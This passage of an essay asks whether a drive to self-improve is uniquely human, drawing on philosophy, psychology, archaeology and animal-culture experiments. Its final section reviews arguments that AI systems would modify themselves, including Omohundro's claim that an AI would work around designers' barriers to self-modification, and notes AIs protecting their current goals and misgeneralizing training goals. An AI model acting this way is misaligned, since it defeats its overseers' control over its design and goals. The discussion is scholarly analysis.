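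Rousseau also thinks this faculty may have been a disaster. It develops all the others, and so produces people's errors and vices as well as their discoveries and virtues. In time it makes man "a tyrant both over himself and over nature". He even blames it for the indignity of old age, when people lose everything they acquired and sink below the animals, which had acquired nothing to lose. He accepts that people's faculties have grown enormously in number and strength, but he thinks people have become less peaceful and innocent, and he denies that the improvement did them good.

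The biologist Julian Huxley is more cheerful in *Transhumanism* (1957). He compares humanity to someone appointed managing director of evolution without being asked. The job, as he describes it, is for individuals, communities and the species to realize human possibilities as fully as they can. His methods are mainly education, better surroundings and techniques for spiritual experience, which he thinks people could learn much as they learn tennis. He defines transhumanism as "man remaining man, but transcending himself", but he also expects an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, an early human who lived several hundred thousand years ago.

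Huxley's standard of fulfilling human potential does not settle which possibilities to pursue. Cruelty is a human possibility, but nobody wants more of it. Possibilities also compete, since the years spent becoming a concert pianist cannot be spent becoming a surgeon. Huxley therefore has to choose, and he favors beauty, understanding, enjoyment and a well-integrated personality. These are attractive choices, but they are his own and do not follow from the idea of fulfilling one's potential. He also asks for "quality of people, not mere quantity", and because he was a longtime supporter of eugenics, it matters a good deal who sets the standard and who has to meet it.

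The philosopher Max More dropped the promise that man would remain man. His *Principles of Extropy* (2003) describes present humans as a stage between an animal past and a posthuman future, in which beings would have capacities far outside the human range. Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* describes the *Principles* as the first full statement of transhumanism. The *Principles* call for physical, intellectual, psychological and ethical self-improvement, and recommend critical thinking and neurochemical enhancement in the same sentence, so nearly all of the violinist's activities fall under one heading.

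More defines extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, functional order, vitality, and "capacity and drive for improvement". He lists the capacity and the drive separately, but the last item is circular because to improve is to gain extropy, and part of having extropy is wanting to improve. The other items give the definition some content, and More adds that growth should be in "healthy directions". The standard for improvement then depends mostly on the word "healthy", which he does not define there.

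### Whether Nietzsche belongs in this company

In *Thus Spake Zarathustra*, written in the 1880s, Nietzsche presents man as an unfinished animal. The prophet Zarathustra announces that "man is something that is to be surpassed". He describes man as a rope stretched between the animal and the Superman (other translators prefer "overhuman"), and says that what is great in man is that he is a bridge and not a goal. People disagree about whether this makes Nietzsche a transhumanist.

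The philosopher Nick Bostrom, himself a leading transhumanist, found only superficial similarities between Nietzsche's thought and transhumanism. Sorgner (2009), in *Nietzsche, the Overhuman, and Transhumanism*, replies that the overhuman and the posthuman are fundamentally similar, while Hauskeller (2010), in *Nietzsche, the Overhuman and the Posthuman*, sides with Bostrom. Horvath and Lovász, in *Transhumanist Nietzsche?*, point out that Nietzsche did not believe in progress and taught *amor fati*, the love of one's fate, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to engineer one's way out of it. Nietzsche clearly influenced transhumanism, though, since Bohan reports in *Nietzsche and Transhumanism* that More names him as a formative source.

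The text mostly supports the skeptics on what "better" means. Zarathustra describes the last man as the most contemptible creature he can think of. The last man has discovered happiness, takes a little poison for pleasant dreams, looks after his health and lives longest of all. The crowd shouts that it wants to be the last man, and someone whose standard is a long, healthy and comfortable life has no obvious reason to disagree. This criticism applies less to Max More than to most transhumanists, since he prefers "challenge over comfort", but he also wants an open-ended lifespan, and Nietzsche places no value on a long life in itself.

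Two further points make it awkward to cite Nietzsche in support of Kurzweil in particular. In the chapter on self-surpassing, Nietzsche has Life say, "I am that which must ever surpass itself," so the drive belongs to every living thing and can't be what makes a being human. The drive also applies to values. Zarathustra says that no good and evil last forever, and that whoever creates new values must first break the old ones. Unlike Pico's climber, who stays on the same ladder, Nietzsche's creator may come to despise the standard that started the climb.

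Nietzsche's Zarathustra has visited a thousand peoples and found a thousand goals, and he says that humanity still lacks a common one. He asks whether this means that humanity itself does not yet exist either. Kurzweil thinks striving is what makes us human, but Zarathustra's question implies that peoples striving toward different goals are not yet one humanity.

### Better by what measure?

All five authors want people to become better, but they would disagree about what to do next. An improvement is a change that scores higher on some measure, so a drive to improve has no content until somebody supplies the measure. *The discipline and the normative deficit*, the opening chapter of a book on posthumanism, criticizes transhumanism on similar grounds. Transhumanists say we should transcend ourselves to become better, which the chapter calls a formal answer, and they call our limits shortcomings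 without explaining why. Those limits served survival well enough and allowed people to produce the Sistine Chapel.

Suppose humanity leaves two lines of descendants, and each line designs a better successor in every generation. One line scores itself on its music and the other on its speed of computation. Both start from the same design, and engineers offer them three ways to change it.

| Design | Music score | Speed score | Music line | Speed line |
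|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present design | 50 | 50 | – | – |
| A: more hardware for hearing and composing | 70 | 40 | An improvement | A decline |
| B: no hearing, shorter circuits | 10 | 90 | A decline | An improvement |
| C: better cooling throughout | 55 | 60 | An improvement | An improvement |

The music line picks A and the speed line picks B. Each sees the other's choice as a step backwards, and neither picks C, the one change they both approve of. After a few generations they may have nothing in common except the habit of upgrading. If they voted together on the choices, knowing that both had a strong drive to improve would not help predict the result.

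In a more extreme case, a third line could seek stillness and count every loss of speed as progress. It would reject every change in speed that the speed line welcomed, but it would have just as much drive. Such a standard is not absurd, since many religious traditions treat wanting less as an achievement that takes years of effort.

Ross (2020), in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, makes a related criticism of Kurzweil. He reads Kurzweil as saying that the essence of the human will is the ability always to say "more", and asks whether a human being is anything more than ceaseless greed. The charge of greed isn't quite fair, because always wanting more can include wanting to be kinder. But it is right to be suspicious of a desire for "more" that doesn't specify more of what.

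### Capability as a neutral standard

Kurzweil does supply a noun, namely "reach", and his defenders could say that reach is a neutral standard. Whatever a being wants, it will probably get more of it if it is cleverer, stronger and longer-lived. The music line and the speed line would both be glad of extra energy and better materials, and people with very different plans mostly want health and money. On this view nobody has to settle the purpose of life before agreeing that greater capability is better. (The same reasoning leads some researchers to expect that machines with almost any goal will try to improve themselves.)

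This neutral standard explains why design C pleases both lines, and why parents who don't know what their children will care about still send them to school. But it works only when a change adds to some capacities and takes nothing from the others. It cannot rank A against B, because each offers more of one capacity and less of another, and comparing them requires deciding how much music is worth how much speed. The standard was supposed to avoid that question. Real enhancements often involve similar trade-offs, because time, energy and space in the skull are limited. Even a drug that sharpens concentration may make it harder to notice anything else.

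Bostrom's definition of the posthuman shows the gap. As Ross reports it, a posthuman has at least one general capacity that greatly exceeds what any current human could attain without technology. A being with a superhuman memory and no affection for anybody would qualify. The definition can be neutral because it doesn't say that posthumans are better off. Bostrom argues for that claim separately, and it needs its own standard.

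Gaining capability is also a poor way to achieve some aims. Rousseau's early man has few wants and can satisfy them all, but each new power brings new wants. Someone who values finishing a marathon through their own effort gains nothing from faster artificial legs that do the running for them. Capacities are also worth having only if their owner eventually uses them. Unless its members enjoyed the preparation itself, a lineage that spent every generation preparing to do more would be like a person who saves for a lifetime and never buys anything.

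A blunter reply is that technology should make lives longer, healthier and happier. *The discipline and the normative deficit* notes that many transhumanists take this for granted. It is a real standard and a good one for most purposes, but it isn't neutral, as the last man shows, and it doesn't come from the drive to improve. A being that adopted it would also have a reason to stop improving when further change no longer made anyone happier.

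### Human nature as the standard

Perfectionism is the view that a good life consists in developing whatever is central to one's nature. Thomas Hurka defends it in *Perfectionism* (1993). He identifies human nature with the properties that are essential to humans and that belong to them as living things. On his account, these are a certain kind of body and the ability to reason about what to believe and what to do. Humans can therefore perfect the body, theoretical reason and practical reason.

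Hurka rejects the idea that our nature consists of whatever traits only humans have. Humans may be the only animals that light fires or kill for fun, but that doesn't make either activity an excellence. And if we discovered a reasoning species on another planet, reasoning would be no less good for us. This view would help Kurzweil if the drive to improve turned out not to be unique to humans, because it could still be central to human life.

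Perfectionism also does better than bare capability with the two lines of descendants, at least at first, while both are still human, because it yields definite verdicts, even if one may disagree with them. Design B destroys a sense, which counts against it as a loss to the body. Its extra speed counts in its favor only if the new being understands more or acts on better reasons, not if it merely finishes the same sums sooner.

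The argument then depends on whether human nature is fixed. Metanexus' *Engaging Transhumanism* describes a series of lectures at Arizona State University in which Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argued that the human mind has an architecture that evolved to do specific jobs, and that human nature is therefore not malleable in the way transhumanists suppose. Their warning against careless tinkering is sound. But a long evolutionary history shows only that human nature has been stable under natural selection, not that it would stay the same if its parts were replaced, as Kurzweil proposes. A fixed nature also would not automatically be a good guide. Evolution left people with urges toward hostility and domination, as More points out, and a perfectionist needs some reason to leave those undeveloped. Hurka's reason is that only essential traits count, so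 his answer depends on which traits he lists as essential.

If engineers could rewrite human nature, a deep enough rewrite would produce something that isn't human, because on Hurka's account a being can't lose an essential human property and still be human. The new being would have its own nature. A perfectionist could still judge it by the old human standard, which gives clear answers, but the new being could reasonably ask why that standard applies to it, since we don't judge birds by how well they live as fish. Judging each generation by its own nature is worse, because designers could then guarantee perfection by aiming low. For example, they could build a creature whose whole nature was to hum one note, and it would count as perfect just for humming it.

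The perfectionist's best option is probably to make reason the standard, because a redesigned being could keep it and develop it much further than we have. But that standard would apply equally to rational aliens or to machines that people had never met, so it no longer depends on human nature. It also leaves a great deal open, since a line of beings devoted to music and one devoted to speed could both be highly rational. The original proposal is useful mainly at the beginning, when the people deciding whether to start rewriting human nature still have it and can ask whether the first changes would develop or destroy it.

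Kurzweil can't easily adopt even that much. If being human just means seeking to extend one's reach, then perfecting human nature means getting better at extending one's reach, and the music line and the speed line both do that. To prefer one, he would have to include more in human nature than that drive, such as the love of creative work he named in 2024.

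## The drive to self-improve in humans and other animals

Kurzweil's claim that humans inherently seek to extend their reach has two testable parts, and either could be false even if the other is true. The first is that humans in general have this drive. The second is that nothing else on Earth has it, since a trait that humans shared with chimpanzees could hardly be "unequivocally human".

### What "a species that seeks" asserts

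A claim about a species can be about all of its members, most of them, or the species as a kind. If Kurzweil means every human, he is wrong, because some people are content as they are. If he means most humans, researchers would have to measure how many people have the drive, sampling many societies and not only universities in rich countries.

On the most charitable reading, his sentence is a generic, a statement about a kind that doesn't say "all" or "most". "Tigers are striped" is a generic, and an albino tiger doesn't make it false. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie has shown that people accept some generics even when most members of the kind don't fit them. They accept "ducks lay eggs", although only adult females do, and "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although the great majority don't.

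The evidence that counts against a generic depends on why people accept it. Tiger cubs grow stripes unless something goes wrong, so the evidence against the claim that tigers have stripes would be healthy tigers that grew up normally without any. A few striking cases are enough for people to accept the claim about mosquitoes. The same is true of "Humans travel to the Moon", since we credit the species with what 24 people did. Much of Kurzweil's evidence is of this type, because it is a history of inventions and very few people invent anything. But by saying "inherently", he makes a claim more like the one about tigers. The evidence against it would be healthy people, or whole societies and periods, in which the drive never developed although nothing had gone wrong.

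If "humans seek to extend their reach" is a generic statement like "tigers have stripes," someone without the drive is still human, just as an albino tiger without stripes is still a tiger. A being with plenty of the drive may not be human, just as a zebra's stripes don't make it a tiger. So the generic reading, though the easiest to defend, doesn't support the second step of Kurzweil's argument, that striving makes merged beings human.

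### What people do after they fail

Psychologists have a rough test of whether people want to improve at something or would rather feel they are already good at it. They tell people they have done badly and watch whether they try again. In *Divergent consequences of success and failure in Japan and North America*, Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2001) found that North Americans who had failed at a task worked less on a follow-up task than those who had succeeded, while Japanese participants who had failed worked more.

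Heine and Raineri (2009), in *Self-Improving Motivations and Collectivism*, describe the procedure of one of these experiments, which they repeated in Chile:

1. Students take a word test that supposedly measures creativity. For example, they have to find the word that connects "sleep", "fantasy" and "day" (it is "dream"). Some get an easy version and others a very hard one.
2. Each student marks the test in private and compares the score with an invented table of other students' results. Those with the easy version learn that they beat most of their fellow students, and those with the hard version learn that they did worse than most.
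3. A computer "crashes", and the experimenter goes to find help. The experimenter leaves a sheet with more word problems on one side and an unrelated line-tracing puzzle on the other, and says that neither is part of the study.
4. From an observation room, the experimenter times how long the student works on each, up to 20 minutes.

The Japanese students clearly worked longer on the word problems after failing than after succeeding. The Americans worked longer after succeeding, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. The 60 Chilean students fit neither pattern.

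| Average time spent by Chilean students | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|
| More word problems | 129 seconds | 134 seconds |
| The new tracing puzzle | 539 seconds | 246 seconds |

Heine and Raineri read this as a sign of self-improvement, since students who had mastered one task looked for another. But the columns add up to 668 seconds after success and 380 after failure. This drop of more than 40% in total effort looks at least as much like discouragement.

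In *Is it Always Good to Provide Positive Feedback to Students?*, Shu and Lam had 109 Chinese and North American students in Hong Kong search a grid for sequences of symbols, and found a pattern closer to the original one. After bad news about their first attempt, the Chinese students spent an average of 772 seconds on the second and the North Americans 646. After good news, the Chinese students spent 739 seconds and the North Americans 782, a difference that could be due to chance. The Chinese students also found more sequences after bad news than after good, while the North Americans found fewer.

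In every group, students who could have sat and waited chose to work on puzzles, which gives mild support to Kurzweil's view. But different things prompted the effort in different places, and Heine and colleagues traced part of the difference to learned beliefs about whether effort helps. After failing, North Americans also decided that the task mattered less, while Japanese students decided that it mattered more. In *Culture and Motivation*, Heine treats self-improvement as one of several motives that vary between cultures, sometimes a great deal.

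These experiments don't refute the generic claim, because a motive can be inherent and still vary in strength, as appetite does. They couldn't establish it either, because the participants were university students, whom schools had already selected for persistence, and spending a few extra minutes on a word puzzle is very different from wanting to exceed the limits of the species.

### Where people stop wanting more

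Studies of enhancement come closer to what Kurzweil has in mind. In four studies, Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to improve various abilities (*Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, 2008). Participants were much more reluctant to improve traits they saw as fundamental to who they are, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as memory. Whether they thought an enhancement was morally acceptable strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it themselves.

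Every case involved a drug, so a general dislike of taking drugs can't explain why people would accept one for memory and refuse one for a trait closer to the self. The preference for drugs that target less fundamental traits disappeared when an advertisement described the drug as enabling people to be who they are, rather than as enhancing them. So people may want to extend their abilities and also remain themselves. Kurzweil's merger would eventually alter the traits that these participants were most reluctant to change.

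Surveys show even more reluctance about brain implants. In November 2021, the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about a chip in the brain that would let them process information faster and more accurately. About 20% said they would want one and 78% said they would not. Only 13% thought widespread use would be good for society, while 56% thought it would be bad. Yet 77% favored allowing such implants to help paralyzed people move, and 64% favored using them to treat mental decline in old age.

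These answers predate Neuralink's first human implant, and opinions may have changed since. They also don't separate a lack of desire from fear of surgery or distrust of the chip's maker. Many people who refuse an implant still improve themselves in other ways, such as by taking evening classes. But most of the people Pew asked were content for a machine to restore what an illness takes away and unwilling to have one add anything more, which is some evidence against the idea that the drive to self-improve leads naturally to merger.

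### A million years of the same tool

Stone tools are the longest record for judging whether the drive to self-improve is inherent, since living people can only show what humans are like now. Toolmakers began shaping handaxes, teardrop-shaped stones with two worked faces, about 1.75 million years ago and were still making them about 200,000 years ago. Handaxes became thinner and more regular over that time, but an archaeologist would recognize one from either end of that period. Older tools also changed slowly. At Namorotukunan in Kenya, David Braun and colleagues (2025) found that toolmakers struck the same kind of sharp flakes for about 300,000 years, through large changes in the climate.

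Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault (2024) counted the steps needed to make stone tools from the past 3.3 million years. They compared the totals with what apes manage and what untaught people produce in experiments. The tools became clearly more complex than individuals could have worked out for themselves only after about 600,000 years ago.

In 2024, Kurzweil dated the first humans to two million years ago. On that dating, humans have spent most of their history making nearly the same tool. Most of these toolmakers weren't *Homo sapiens*, which appeared about 300,000 years ago, but Kurzweil can't easily use that as a defense because he counts them as human.

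He could better reply that wood and hide rot, so the makers of handaxes may have been inventive in materials that left no trace. They may also have wanted to do better but lacked the means. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, argue that the means were largely social. Hunter-gatherers live in camps with many people who aren't their relatives, and they often move between camps. Migliano and Vinicius think this kind of network allowed skills to spread, combine and accumulate, and that our earlier ancestors, who lived more like apes, didn't have it. A gifted toolmaker in a small, isolated band could die without passing on an improvement, like Rousseau's discoverers of fire.

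Raymond Corbey and colleagues suggested in 2016 that making handaxes was partly genetic, as birdsong is. If so, the toolmakers may not have been trying to improve anything.

We can't tell from the stones which of these is right. They are weak evidence that the drive was missing and much stronger evidence that the drive alone isn't enough to advance technology. If our ancestors had it all along, their technology still improved very little for more than a million years, so something else has to explain why it later improved much faster.

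### Skills that build up over generations

The usual candidate for that something else is cumulative culture. A behavior is cultural if animals learn it from one another and it persists in the group. Culture becomes cumulative when somebody improves the behavior, others learn the improved version, and somebody improves it again. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025) describes this as a ratchet and notes a common further condition, that no individual could invent the result alone. Nuclear physics meets this condition, since nobody starting from scratch could split an atom in one lifetime.

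Researchers no longer think that only humans have culture. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* (2025) reports archaeological evidence that chimpanzees have cracked nuts with stone hammers for more than 4,000 years. It also describes bighorn sheep that people moved to places where earlier populations had died out. The sheep didn't migrate at first, but over decades their descendants traveled further each spring and became better at reaching fresh grass as it appeared higher up the mountains.

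Pigeons have done something similar in an experiment. When researchers repeatedly replaced one bird in pairs that flew home together, those pairs found shorter routes sooner than fixed pairs or single birds did. Newcomers strayed from the usual path and the pairs kept the changes that helped, so no pigeon needed to want a better route for its successors. But a single pigeon could in principle have found the final route by itself, so skeptics could still say that only humans learn from others what they could never have worked out alone.

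### Two puzzle boxes

Two experiments published on the same day in March 2024 tested that last claim. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, built a box with sugar solution under a clear lid. A bee could turn the lid by pushing a red tab, but first it had to push aside a blue tab that blocked the red one, and it got no reward for that step.

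Bees from three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, for 12 days in two colonies and 24 in the third, and opened none. Even the bees trained as demonstrators would not touch the blue tab on the box until researchers put sugar under it, and the researchers had to withdraw the sugar gradually to keep the bees from quitting. Fifteen untrained bees each foraged beside a demonstrator for 30 to 40 sessions. Five learned to open the box, although nobody had rewarded them for pushing the blue tab.

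All five bees that learned to open the box had followed demonstrators that squeezed between the two tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five bees whose demonstrators made two separate pushes learned to open it. Bridges and colleagues suggest that a bee following closely behind a squeezing demonstrator will squeeze through too, so it can learn the whole sequence without imitating in any demanding sense. They acknowledge that one bee in a million might open the box unaided.

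Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a box, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open against a spring, put the ball in and let the drawer close. No chimpanzee managed this in three months, although about 75 balls were lying around. The boxes stayed for another eight months with less supervision, and caretakers never found a ball inside.

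The researchers next trained one female from each group, in eight sessions of about 20 minutes, and let the others watch. Over two months, 14 more chimpanzees learned to work the box, each after seeing at least nine successes. By the study's most cautious estimate, a typical female who had watched ten successes would learn more than five times as fast as one who had watched none.

This result bears on a dispute over whether apes copy know-how. Some researchers hold that they never do, and that each ape reinvents its group's habits within a "zone of latent solutions", the range of things that any member of the species could work out alone. Working the box seems to lie outside that zone. But van Leeuwen and colleagues leave open whether the chimpanzees copied the actions or only learned from others which objects and places mattered. Apes also have limits that demonstrations don't remove. *Naïve,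 adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* (2023) describes four chimpanzees that went through six social learning conditions without learning to make and use such tools, as hominids did more than two million years ago.

The two box experiments remove one supposed difference between humans and other animals, but they don't show cumulative improvement. In both cases people invented the technique and trained the first animal to use it, and no bee or chimpanzee then added a further step. The bees soon lost interest in boxes they couldn't open. The chimpanzees were more determined, and in each group they once broke the lid off and took the peanuts. This got them past a limitation, but they seem to have wanted the food, and there is no sign that they wanted to become better at opening boxes.

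### Open-endedness

If other animals can accumulate culture too, something else must explain the reach of human culture. Morgan and Feldman (2024) propose an explanation in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*. (Thomas Morgan, an anthropologist, is not the Morgan who denies that minds and machines can merge.) They compare human culture with animal culture and with two other ways parents affect offspring: chemical marks that change how genes work without altering them, and influences such as maternal care. Changes can accumulate in all of these, and some transmit them faithfully, but in the nonhuman cases the accumulation eventually stops.

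When a new leafcutter ant queen founds a colony, she brings a mouthful of her mother's fungus with her. Ants have done this for so many millions of years that their fungus now differs genetically from wild fungus, but they have accumulated these changes in only one crop. The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* notes that human cultures, by contrast, cover an expanding range of activities that includes clothing, table manners and storytelling.

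Morgan and Feldman trace the difference between human and animal cultures to how people think through tasks. In ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Morgan gives the example of making his sons' breakfast. He has to fetch the pots, combine the ingredients, cook them and serve the result, and each of these subgoals has its own steps that he must take in the right order. Other animals may be unable to imagine long sequences or subgoals, which would limit what their cultures can contain. Morgan thinks human culture "never has to stop" because people can keep nesting one task inside another.

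This fits the animal evidence well. The bees struggled because the first push was a subgoal with no reward of its own, and they succeeded when a demonstrator's movement fused the two pushes into one. But "never has to stop" goes beyond what anyone can observe. Human culture hasn't stopped recently, though the handaxe shows that our lineage once came close to stopping for a very long time. Either the capacity for open-ended culture arrived late or it can go unused.

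Researchers still disagree about how deep the difference is. *Atypical tool and object use in wild immature chimpanzees* (2025) describes human and ape culture as differing mainly in copying method and scale, including how often and how fast new behaviors arise and spread. *The evolution of the concepts of 'primate culture' in Western science* (2026) treats the older question of whether other primates have cumulative culture at all as unresolved. It cites a review of 50 years of potato washing by Japanese macaques that found cumulative culture "at least in a simple form".

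Winters and Charbonneau (2026), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution*, accept that human culture is uniquely open-ended and ask how a society could get that way. Their computer model represents a society's problems and goals as one string of zeros and ones and its techniques, norms and knowledge as another. The closer the match, the more effective the culture:

effectiveness = 1 − (edits needed to turn one string into the other ÷ length of the longer string).

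Suppose the problems are 1010 and the culture is 1000. One edit would make them match, so effectiveness is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. If the society takes on a new problem and its string becomes 10101, the same culture is two edits away and effectiveness falls to 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Taking on problems therefore makes a society less effective, at least for a while, but it also raises the resources the society could obtain if its culture caught up. The society needs resources to change either string, so if it runs out, it can't change any more.

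Simulated societies extremely rarely grew without limit. They did so only when they selected strongly for useful changes in both their culture and their goals, with enough randomness to keep them from settling down. The model partly builds in the need for new goals, because it assumes that longer strings of problems offer more resources. The rarity of unlimited growth is more informative, because it suggests that a species could have every mental capacity that Morgan and Feldman describe and still spend a million years making handaxes.

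### A desire, a capacity or a social process

The desire to do better is common among humans, but it varies with culture, and many people don't want to improve the traits they care about most. It may still take a form in humans that no other animal shares. To want to overcome a limitation, one has to see it as a limitation and imagine being without it. A child who plays scales today to perform in the spring is pursuing a subgoal within a subgoal. If Morgan and Feldman are right about what other animals can't imagine, other animals can't want to improve themselves in this way. Young songbirds practice their songs for weeks before they get them right, but a bird could do that without imagining itself as a better singer.

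So the desire, in the form that matters to Kurzweil, probably depends on the capacity, although the capacity can exist without the desire. Progress also doesn't require many people to want it. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (2024) reviews experiments in which chains of participants pass on designs for objects such as paper airplanes and baskets. The designs can improve from one generation to the next even when nobody understands why they work, as long as people copy the successful ones. The participants only had to do well at their own task, like the farmers who transform a crop by saving seed.

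The same process can also preserve things that aren't improvements. In *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026) had participants develop a solution over several trials and pass instructions to the next person, while varying how the task looked. Wasteful and useless solutions developed and lasted because they appealed to the mind, much as bloodletting did for centuries. A society that copies what seems right will accumulate many practices, but how many of them are improvements depends on whether anyone checks.

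A social process therefore most likely sets humans apart from other animals. It depends on people's unusual ability to learn almost any sequence of steps from one another, add to it and take on new goals as they go. The desire to improve speeds this process up, but many people can benefit when only a few have it.

That favors the later of Kurzweil's two formulations in 2005, which attributes the drive to a civilization. The handaxes and the surveys both cast doubt on the earlier one, which describes an inherent drive. But there is no obvious reason why only humans could take part in a process of learning and passing on. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2026) reports an experiment in which people learned and kept a strategy found by a machine, which none of the 195 people in the first generation had discovered.

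## Machines that improve themselves

Kurzweil forecasts that the machine part of a merged mind will eventually do almost all of its thinking. If machines also strive to get past their limits, nobody could identify the striving in such a mind as the part that stayed human.

### Good's argument and what it leaves out

I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, strictly establishes only that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a better machine. An explosion needs two further things. One is that improvements must not become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them. If the first machine takes a year to design its successor and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time is

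1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2 years,

however many generations there are. If every generation takes a year because the problems get harder at the same rate as the machines get cleverer, the machines improve steadily and nothing explodes.

Something must also prompt the machine to improve itself. In an earlier version of the argument, Good (1962) says people supply the motive. They educate the machine, teach it how it is built, and "ask it to design a far more economical and larger machine". The 1965 version also keeps people in charge, since Good calls the ultraintelligent machine the last invention anyone need make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge doubted that it would stay docile. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he writes that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. It would then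 need its own reason to build a successor, and Good doesn't give one.

### A reason for almost any machine

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro supplied the missing reason in "The Basic AI Drives". By a drive, Omohundro (2008) means a tendency that a system will have unless its designers do something to counteract it. The argument for a drive to self-improve goes like this:

1. An intelligent system has some goal and takes the actions that it expects to serve that goal best. The goal can be anything.
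2. A powerful enough system can change its own software or hardware, so such changes are among its possible actions.
3. A change that makes it learn faster or work more efficiently helps with everything it does afterwards.
4. Few other actions pay off for so long, so the system has a strong reason to look for such changes and make them.

His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short lecture on the paper, is a robot that plays chess. Suppose it plays 100 games a day and wins 60, and could win 80 if it stopped for ten days to rewrite its software. It would lose 600 wins by stopping, then make them up over the next 30 days by winning 20 more games a day. A robot that expects to run for years should therefore stop and upgrade, even though its only goal is to win at chess, while one whose owner will scrap it in a month should keep playing.

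Omohundro also sees a danger for the system itself. A change that subtly altered its goal would make it act against its present goal for the rest of its existence. He therefore expects systems to study themselves to work out exactly what their goals are before they alter anything. He expects them to modify themselves after that, and he doesn't expect designers to be able to stop them. A system without access to its own code would treat the barrier as a problem to solve, and one with a built-in revulsion to changing itself could build a second program to run the improved version.

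He calls self-improvement "in some sense a force of nature" and cites as an example the $8 billion people then spent each year on the self-improvement industry. So he explains the human drive and the machine drive in the same way. Bostrom (2012) generalized the idea. Under his instrumental convergence thesis, intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. If that is right, a drive to self-improve comes from having a goal and being able to plan, and does not require human ancestry.

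Kurzweil could answer that such a machine improves itself only as a means to other goals, while people want improvement for its own sake. That is true of some people, but others train to win a medal. An engineer could also make self-improvement a machine's final goal by rewarding it for improving.

### Whether the drive really follows

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out that something can be worth having without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, yet few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take years and probably fail. It would likewise be a mistake for an AI whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible to redesign itself first. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, also distinguishes what is worth having from what is worth pursuing.

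Gallow then tests the thesis with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes that we know nothing about what it wants. Its desires are a function *D* that gives a number to every complete way the world could go, *W*. The value of an act *A* to Sia is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each world is if Sia does *A*:

value of *A* = Σ *P*ₐ(*W*) × *D*(*W*).

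Gallow picks desires at random, without favoring any possible world in advance, and asks which acts would be rational given those desires. For any two acts, such as upgrading and carrying on as before, either is equally likely to be the rational choice.

When there are three or more options, acts with predictable results are more likely to come out best. An act with one certain result gets the number that Sia gives to that world, which may be very high or very low. An act that could lead to a hundred different worlds gets the average of a hundred random numbers, which will usually be middling and so rarely the best or worst score. Since Sia can't easily predict what it would choose after becoming cleverer, the results of upgrading seem less predictable than those of most acts. Gallow concludes that random desires create no bias towards cognitive enhancement and perhaps a slight bias against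 it.

He does find a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later, and in many decisions a bias towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose Sia can keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or accept new desires that will make it take the first prize. Two of the three possible outcomes involve keeping its desires, so if the values of the outcomes are random draws of the same kind, the best outcome will be one of those two in two cases out of three.

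Gallow's proofs are sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on choosing desires at random. A random desire might rank one future above another because of where a single leaf fell. People build machines to make money, win arguments and cure diseases, and many different futures would satisfy each of those aims. Gallow acknowledges that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want that task done, but sets the point aside. If a machine does want its task done, greater ability is often worth pursuing, at least when the task is long and difficult. So Omohundro's argument probably holds for machines with ambitious, long-running goals, but not for minds in general. That is still a problem for Kurzweil, because those are the goals that companies most want to give their machines.

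### Why a machine might hold back

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that even machines like these would usually choose not to improve themselves. He says people have reason to worry about building an AI more capable than themselves, because they can't be sure it will share their goals, and that an AI considering building a better AI is in the same position. He uses words such as "want" and "fear" for convenience, meaning only that the system would act as if it had such states.

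Salib argues that an AI might not pass on its own goal by training its successor on the one its makers used, because AIs often don't acquire the goal their makers intended. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which took a key. Keys were scarce during training, so the AI learned to collect every key it found. When the researchers then tested it with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

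Salib imagines an AI that people train to make paper clips. It happens to learn to value bending metal, because bending earned it rewards. If it trains a more capable successor with the same rewards, the successor may discover that casting clips in molds is faster and come to value casting. The factory would get more paper clips, but the first AI, which cares about bending, would see the successor as a failure and a rival. The first AI also can't simply copy its love of bending into the successor, because what it learned is spread across billions of numerical settings that nobody knows how to read.

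An AI that modifies itself instead of building a separate successor still risks ending up with different goals. Exact copies would share its goals, but if each copy wants to be the one that bends the metal, they will compete for it. Salib considers faster hardware a fairly safe upgrade, though he thinks a mind running at a very different speed might come to want different things.

The AI Salib describes resembles the young people who were reluctant to take drugs that would alter their most fundamental traits. Omohundro also noticed the risk that self-improvement could change machines in this way, but he expected it to make them careful, while Salib expects it to make them stop improving themselves.

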